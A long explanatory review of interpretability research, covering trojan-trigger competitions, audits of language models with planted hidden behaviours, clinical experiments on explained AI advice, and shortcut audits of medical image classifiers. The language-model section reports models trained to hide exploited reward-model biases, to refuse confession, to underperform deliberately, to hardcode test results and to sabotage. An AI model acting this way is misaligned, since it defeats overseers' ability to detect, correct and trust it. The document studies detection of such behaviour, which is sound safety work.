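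To test whether people could make this guess, Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For every fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best single method led to a correct choice in 49% of cases. The group that saw all nine methods' images did better still, though the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people recognise the triggers that depended on style.

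Images made to activate single hidden neurons were less helpful than images made to activate the network's output. The team thinks that several neurons usually detect a trigger together, and that many of the neurons they visualised contributed little to detecting it.

Multiple choice makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where nobody lists eight possible causes of a mistake. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that was more realistic in this respect. Researchers could use any method to find four secret triggers in the same network. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one found only the spoon.

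One of the two complete solutions was TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that needs the name of a concept instead of a collection of pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations. Software can then test thousands of words and rank them by how strongly each affects an answer. Most of the highest-ranked words would normally describe the answer itself, so the method also tests a clean network and looks for words that matter only to the faulty one. The other complete solution, which improved on the image generator, also used a clean network for comparison.

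A clean copy of a standard ImageNet classifier is easy to find, but a hospital usually doesn't have one of its own network. If the hospital trained a second network on the same records, both would probably learn that asthma protects patients from pneumonia, and comparing them would show nothing unusual.

The competition also set a record for helping ordinary participants identify the 12 original triggers. The style triggers remained difficult to identify, and Casper and colleagues suggest that either current methods can't make them visible or people can't recognise them when they are visible.

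### Hidden behaviour in language models

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a comparable test on a language model in 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they had trained it to exploit several invented biases in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. They had also trained it not to admit this. Because the biases were invented, nobody could detect them just by reading the answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams who didn't know the secret tried to find it with auditing tools, and that three succeeded.

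Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. This can reveal information that the model has learned to leave out of its own answers. However, the number of successful teams does not by itself show which tools helped them succeed, and the exercise cannot be repeated with people who already know the secret. In another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

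To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with a language model that investigates other models. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess in one of two ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous rule for an investigator that doesn't know where to look.

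The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool reached 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many different passages for the investigated model to continue. Five tools that examined the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these five tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

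Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but in one case they clearly did. The investigated model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and ordinary conversation revealed this in only one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about policy and succeeded eight times. Yet the tool that wrote passages for the model to continue succeeded 15 times.

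The investigator sometimes had relevant evidence but did not reach the right conclusion. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools produced false leads. When the team altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator pursued these confessions, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

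A person might interpret the same evidence better, or make the same mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may depend less on having tools carefully set up for them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an automated investigator that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. The study used a different set of models, so the figures are hard to compare.

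### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. The pasted triggers in their network worked at least 92% of the time. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was weaker, since it only lowered the predicted risk. A behaviour planted in a language model may also stand out because it comes from a short burst of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations.

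Planted faults can also be harder to find, because they are often arbitrary. A doctor would have medical reasons to suspect the asthma pattern, but knowing about insects or cutlery would not lead anyone to suspect that a fork makes the model answer "cicada". Experiments with arbitrary triggers and online workers give experts no chance to use such knowledge. Some natural faults would not stand out to a doctor either, because a shortcut can agree with medical expectations for the wrong reason.

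How researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the tool used to find it. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours in the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It found only 22.2% in the hardest models, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. A success rate on one group would therefore be weak evidence of how well the tools work on a real model whose faults arose in some other way.

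Most of these experiments used only models with something to find. The participants who chose among eight triggers never saw a network without a trigger, and every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. An explanation that made every model look faulty could therefore do well, as long as it sometimes pointed to the right fault. A person who examines a real model must first decide whether anything is wrong with it, so tests should also include sound models.

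In a small test of this kind at Anthropic, a person working with an automated investigator examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this once in 32 tries on average. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so the result gives little indication of how well the person would have done against a model that does.

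## Experiments on decisions made with explained advice

A person who audits a model can reject it altogether. A doctor who uses one usually has to decide about a single patient, with advice that may be right or wrong. An explanation improves her decisions if it makes her more likely to accept right advice or to reject wrong advice. If it only makes the AI more convincing, it will help with right advice and do harm with wrong advice. The total effect then depends on how often the AI is right:

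change in accuracy = a × gain when the advice is right − (1 − a) × loss when it is wrong

Here a is the share of cases in which the advice is correct. An experiment that includes only cases with correct advice can't detect any harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports on a pilot that used only such cases. The same explanations might have made wrong advice just as convincing.

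### Written explanations for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people with no medical background to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A second group also saw a GradCAM heat map, and a third saw similar photographs with the same label as the prediction. A fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text. The table shows how much the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

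| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the two figures for written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These figures are percentage points, because the overall changes in the table average 6.1, the difference between people's accuracy with the AI (75.8%) and without it (69.7%).

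Much of this change comes from the prediction itself. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same size, the explanation would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four groups. The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035), but its confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 9.3 points.

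Overall accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though a missed melanoma can be fatal. Most of the improvement came from moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed moles, so an average gain of 6.1 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever a separate image classifier had predicted, so its text could be plausible without reflecting how the classifier reached its prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, a recognised warning sign. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations, but many that were unclear or only partly present. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the written explanations, heat maps and similar photographs. When the AI was right,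 lay people did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map or poorly chosen photographs. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation gives people a complete story, whereas they have to interpret a heat map themselves. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

### People who start with the right answer

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar pattern among 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China. For each of 15 patient descriptions, the students divided 100% among five drugs according to how likely each drug was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided it again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time across the whole question bank, while the students scored 61.7% on an initial test. Accuracy here means the probability that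 a student gave to the right drug.

When the advice was right, students gave the right drug an 87.4% chance without an explanation and a 93.7% chance with one, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, an explanation lowered that chance from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Overall, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Wrong advice was very harmful even without an explanation, since a student who knew nothing and considered every drug equally likely would have given the right one a 20% chance.

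The loss was mainly among students who had started with the right answer. When they received wrong advice, they assigned the right drug a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations barely helped them when the advice was right, because they were already assigning that drug about 96%. Among students who started with the wrong answer, explaining right advice raised the probability they assigned to the right drug by nearly 14 points. Explaining wrong advice lowered it little, because they had assigned that drug little probability to begin with.

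Khanna and colleagues estimate how much the students trusted the AI by comparing their answers with Bayes' rule. Suppose a student gives a drug probability p before the AI recommends it, the AI is right with probability μ, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four drugs. She should then give the drug

p × μ ÷ [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

With p = 30% and μ = 73%, this is about 82%. If she goes up to 95%, she is behaving as if the AI were about 92% accurate. On average, students with explanations behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so even these students relied on the AI somewhat more than its record justified.

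Khanna and colleagues call all of this excess overreliance, but their formula assumes that a student learns only from the recommendation. If the explanation correctly reminds her why one drug suits the patient better than another, she has good reason to go above 82%. The results for wrong advice are better evidence of a problem, because in those cases the explanation led students away from the right drug.

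To convey the AI's uncertainty, the experiment showed half the students its two preferred drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw one drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two drops is small relative to their standard errors (2.4 and 2.1 points), so it may be due to chance. Among students given explanations, those who saw percentages still gave the right drug more often than those who saw one drug (11.6% compared with 7.3%), perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes right.

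### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in the three diagnoses they thought most likely. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians can check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people take the explanation itself as a reason to believe the AI.

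The physicians may have been less resistant to wrong advice than this suggests. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only in cases that a person would otherwise have got right, and without the AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis was misled, but her score stayed the same. The tasks also differed, because anyone deciding between melanoma and mole is automatically right if they reject wrong advice, while a physician who rejects one wrong skin disease still has to find the right one among hundreds.

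The physicians also underused correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. They would have been right in about 79% of cases if they had always adopted the AI's diagnosis. Many of them probably listed the AI's diagnosis below their own. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been underreliance on all advice.

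Physicians improved most with the bare prediction, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for written explanations. But the difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval ran from 21 points worse to 4 points better with written explanations. Written explanations seemed to help physicians recognise when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without the AI. This could be useful in practice, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

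Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found a larger share of deferential participants among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037). This measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance, because a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of being wrong on both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so could be classed as deferential. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

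Khanna and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of knowledge. Among their medical students, those who knew more and were suitably unsure of their answers gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Students who knew less but were confident gained much more than they lost. Both experiments make sense if knowledge helps people notice bad explanations but also gives them more right answers that a bad explanation can lead them to abandon. The physicians in the skin disease experiment rarely had the right answer to begin with, so that experiment could hardly reveal the second effect.

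### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Experts might benefit more from a long argument they can check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

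Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points more often than those given the short answer (p = 0.040). Neither those given the short answer nor those given the list did significantly better than those without AI. The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so the 7.2-point difference reflects the effect of more explanation at least as much as the effect of having any explanation at all.

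Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. They were correct in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave short answers, a difference of one patient in 20. Radiologists followed correct short answers about 90% of the time, so correct advice on one more patient could have raised their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis. When they controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (p = 0.016). When they instead controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage stayed at about 7 points but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081). They also looked only at patients for whom the three kinds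 of advice were all right or all wrong. For these patients, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This last comparison most directly removes differences in whether the advice was correct, but it leaves out many of the difficult patients, for whom advice might matter most.

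The rates at which radiologists followed right and wrong advice are more informative. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, the table counts only the first diagnosis.

| Form of advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
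| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find errors in the advice. That fits the comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the short answer. Those two differ greatly only in the middle column, where GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis for partly wrong reasons. Radiologists who read such reasoning in full still accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time. This helped their accuracy, but it hardly suggests that they rejected conclusions whose reasoning was faulty. The percentages come from few patients, who differ from row to row, and GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong for only four of the 20.

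The list seems to have misled radiologists most. For a woman with a melanoma that had spread from her eye, GPT-4 listed five other diagnoses, starting with metastatic carcinoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. The list's first diagnosis was also right only 65% of the time, less often than the other forms of advice, so the radiologists who saw it had more wrong advice to reject.

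GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, just as the AI alone had done better than the participants in the hotel-review experiment. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept more of GPT-4's answers.

### Heat maps, boxes and similar cases

Explanations that highlight part of an image have had small effects on experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

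Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used an explanation closer to the way dermatologists reason. Their classifier identifies a visible characteristic that doctors use to recognise melanomas and marks where it appears. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with only the classifier's prediction, then again with the explanation added. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or roughly one more correct image for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

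The explanation always came second, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from a second look at the images. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a dermatologist may get better at the task without remembering particular images. Their overall figures also combine the classifier's right and wrong predictions. In the cases they used to analyse eye movements, agreement with the classifier rose from 85.5% to 87.4%, so dermatologists may have improved partly by following it more often.

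The eye movements show that the dermatologists looked at the display before accepting the AI's predictions. When they agreed with a bare prediction, their gaze rested on an average of 14.2 points of the display, compared with 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists evidently looked longer at cases where they and the AI differed, and a little longer at all cases when there was an explanation to read. Eye movements cannot show whether a doctor was checking the AI's reason or looking for her own evidence.

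Years of experience made no difference to how much these dermatologists gained from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which those with more experience gained more, although the overall gain in accuracy was not significant. That experiment measured experience by how regularly people used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, which may be a better measure of skill at this task than years in the profession. The earlier version also displayed every characteristic the classifier predicted, including unlikely ones, which more experienced users may have been better at ignoring. The later version displayed only the most confident predictions.

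The type of visual explanation can also matter. In an experiment on chest X-rays, 220 American doctors received advice that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some saw boxes around the abnormal areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. With right advice, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with the typical X-ray. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was right. Boxes show doctors where to look, while the comparison requires them to study two images. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show that boxes are better than no explanation. Radiologists also prepared both the advice and the explanations to imitate an AI system, so the explanations didn't describe an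 actual network.

### Explanations that reveal a bad reason

In most of these experiments, a wrong diagnosis came with an explanation that made it look reasonable. A fairer test of explanation would pair a wrong diagnosis with a visibly bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by deliberately building bias into some of their models. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 American clinicians to predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without. The clinicians, who included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

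Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with no AI. Biased predictions reduced accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did highlight irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have concluded that the model was not looking for signs of disease in the lungs or heart.

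These clinicians worked in hospitals, where the three diseases are common, so they probably had more right answers to lose than the physicians who struggled to name skin diseases from photographs. That may be why wrong advice harmed the clinicians so visibly and apparently did not harm the physicians. Medical knowledge may also not be enough to interpret a map of what a model used. Unless someone had told her that a highlighted bone meant the model was unreliable, a clinician might take it for a faint clue she had missed or an unimportant flaw in the map. Good average results can hide this kind of harm, because a model biased against one group of patients may be right most of the time for everyone else. For patients in that group, a is low and the loss when the advice is wrong matters most.

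### Seeing the advice first

In the skin experiments, half the participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared. After two rounds, Xu and colleagues found no difference in overall accuracy between the groups, for either lay people or physicians.

They nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide first. When the advice came first, the share of lay people they class as deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this was not significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to wrong advice. The team divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points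 corresponds to three or four people. As described above, the measure can also count people as deferential when they don't know the answer.

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's will at least notice when the two disagree, but a persuasive explanation can still mislead her. All the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer first, and explanations still drew them towards wrong drugs. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors received them before forming a hypothesis and did little if they came later. Both could be true, because early advice helps a doctor who would not have thought of the right disease but can mislead one who would have.

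### From vignettes to patients

Nearly all these experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions or images of patients that participants judged on a screen. Vignettes let researchers know the right answer and give different people different explanations of the same case, but they leave out much of what doctors normally rely on. The physicians who diagnosed skin diseases could not ask about symptoms, touch the skin or find out the patient's age. Their accuracy of 11.5% is therefore a poor guide to how well they diagnose people in their clinics, and the 21.5 points they gained from the AI may be a poor guide to how much the AI would help there.

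The mix of cases is also artificial. Half the lesions in the melanoma experiments were malignant, while most lesions a dermatologist sees are harmless. A doctor who expects half her cases to be cancer may accept a warning she would normally question. The radiologists' patients came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which researchers value for its instructive cases. The researchers' choice of cases also affects how often the AI is wrong, and by the formula at the start, that error rate partly determines whether an explanation appears to help.

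In a single session, people have little chance to learn where the AI fails. A radiologist who used the same system for a year might discover that it misses certain fractures and stop trusting its explanations of them. Or she might get used to it being right and stop reading the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues measured each radiologist at one point in time and say longer studies are needed.

Participants' mistakes also harmed nobody. Khanna and colleagues tried to make the stakes more real by paying students for accurate answers and donating money to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in proportion to the students' accuracy. But a donation is very different from responsibility for a patient, and the scoring counted all wrong drugs equally, although one may be nearly as good as the right drug and another may be dangerous. A wrong diagnosis may lead only to an unnecessary test, or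 a later test may correct it before treatment begins.

Lay people also face a different choice outside the experiment. Someone who photographs a mole at home needs to decide whether to see a doctor, not name the mole correctly. In the experiment, mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma lost participants one point, as did the reverse. At home, if a fluent explanation wrongly convinces her that the mole is a melanoma, a doctor can examine it and reassure her, but if it wrongly convinces her that the mole is harmless, she may never make an appointment.

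## Audits of real models and studies of workplaces

Researchers can sometimes examine a network that its users can't, such as one that classifies photographs of moles taken at home. In an audit, they look for faults that nobody deliberately planted in the model. They can confirm a fault once they suspect it, but they can't tell how many they missed because they have no list of the faults to check against.

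### A tag on photographs of horses

A model that gets right answers from a shortcut is often called a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, the horse was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a classifier of this kind. It was not a deep network but used an older technique called Fisher vectors. The team compared it with a deep network on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test scores. To explain single answers, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the pixels:

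R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for "horse", and each R is one pixel's share of that output. The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's maps instead highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The team confirmed the shortcut by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's classification from "car" to "horse". These tests are better evidence than the heat maps, which divide the output among parts of the image but don't necessarily show which edits would change it.

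People can't inspect thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed software that makes a map for every picture of a class and groups the maps by similarity. For the older classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that this summary needs no human interaction, which is true of the sorting, but a person still has to recognise the tag and know that it has nothing to do with horses.

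The grouping also exposed a fault in the deep network. When software grouped the heat maps for "aeroplane", one group highlighted the borders of the pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this fault when it inspected the heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, which is good evidence that grouping helps. Grouping would probably help less with a shortcut that appears in a different place in each picture, because the maps would have little in common.

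Whether an odd strategy is a fault can depend on what the model is for, as with the insurer's use of the pneumonia model. The team also examined a network that played a pinball video game, and the heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. This works well in the game, but a real pinball machine would tilt after a few hard shoves.

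### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported many networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited networks of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They had to train the networks themselves because, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers had usually published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models. The audit is therefore evidence about a common way of building such networks, and only indirect evidence about any particular network.

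Training datasets usually took COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another. The team's first collection did the same, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mainly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources as a shortcut. A second collection seemed safer because all its X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

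Both sets of networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they had learned from, but AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other. Using images from a single region did not solve the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models lost accuracy too. The drop also remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it. Shortcuts are the most likely explanation, though a network that used only real signs of disease might also lose some accuracy on images that another hospital had processed differently.

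To find the shortcuts, the team first made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team then trained generative networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The altered images usually changed the audited networks' answers, but this didn't show which alteration was responsible, so the team next edited one feature at a time.

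For one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers. The network's output was in log odds, which convert to a probability p as follows:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

With its own marker, the model gave the X-ray without COVID-19 log odds of −13.86, or a probability of COVID-19 of about one in a million. With the marker from the other X-ray, the log odds rose to −0.01, or about 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the output more. The other X-ray still had a probability of about 99% after the swap, so the marker did not reverse its diagnosis.

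In this audit, the test at another hospital revealed that something was wrong before anyone looked at an explanation. The explanations and edits were useful for finding out what it was. However, a test elsewhere can miss a shortcut that works in both places. In the Spanish collection, 58.1% of the COVID-19 X-rays but only 4.7% of the others were taken from front to back, the reverse of the usual direction. A model that recognised only the direction would have an AUC of

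(0.581 + 0.953) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77

This is as high as the better of the two results on outside data, and such a model would do equally well at any hospital with the same imbalance.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise the direction of an X-ray and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals. They also found that the COVID-19 networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed in a similar way in both collections. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that such shortcuts can carry over to new hospitals. They do not measure how much of the remaining performance the shortcuts account for.

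Engineers can find some shortcuts without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can tell a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest, a network trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The sharpness and contrast classifiers could do this in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets prepared by medical professionals. Engineers can run this test before they train a network, but it covers only properties that someone has thought to test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader check, in which software examines a whole collection and suggests which X-rays a person should review.

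### Altering skin images until the answer changes

Saliency maps are not well suited to skin classifiers, because a heat map can show that a lesion matters without showing whether its colour or its pattern was responsible. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, instead used counterfactual images, which show how a picture could have differed to get another answer. They audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the team built the fifth to imitate the winner of a competition. The audit had four steps:

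1. For each classifier, the team trained a generative model to alter an image in two directions, until the classifier called one version benign and the other malignant. The training rewarded realistic images that stayed close to the original, and discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's answer.
2. They discarded pairs that failed to produce both answers or that had visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They chose the version that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
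4. The team counted how often the dermatologists mentioned each difference and which version showed more of it. They assigned it a direction if it was at least twice as common in one version as in the other.

If the dermatologists saw pinker skin in the benign version of 30 pairs and in the malignant version of 10, the team would conclude that pinkness usually pushes that classifier towards "benign". If the numbers were 30 and 20, the team would not conclude that pinkness pushes it in either direction.

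The dermatologists examined thousands of images, some taken through a dermatoscope and some with an ordinary camera. The table shows several of the differences they found.

| Difference | Usual effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Dermatologists interpret it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | A recognised warning sign |
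| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for one classifier | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | May indicate age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | More benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant in others | May indicate where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker image | Varies by classifier | Almost certainly irrelevant, since it reflects lighting or camera settings |
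| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | May reflect skin tone or lighting, and either would be a concern |

The most common difference was a darker lesion, which appeared in most pairs. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier that treated darker lesions as more benign in dermatoscope images. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

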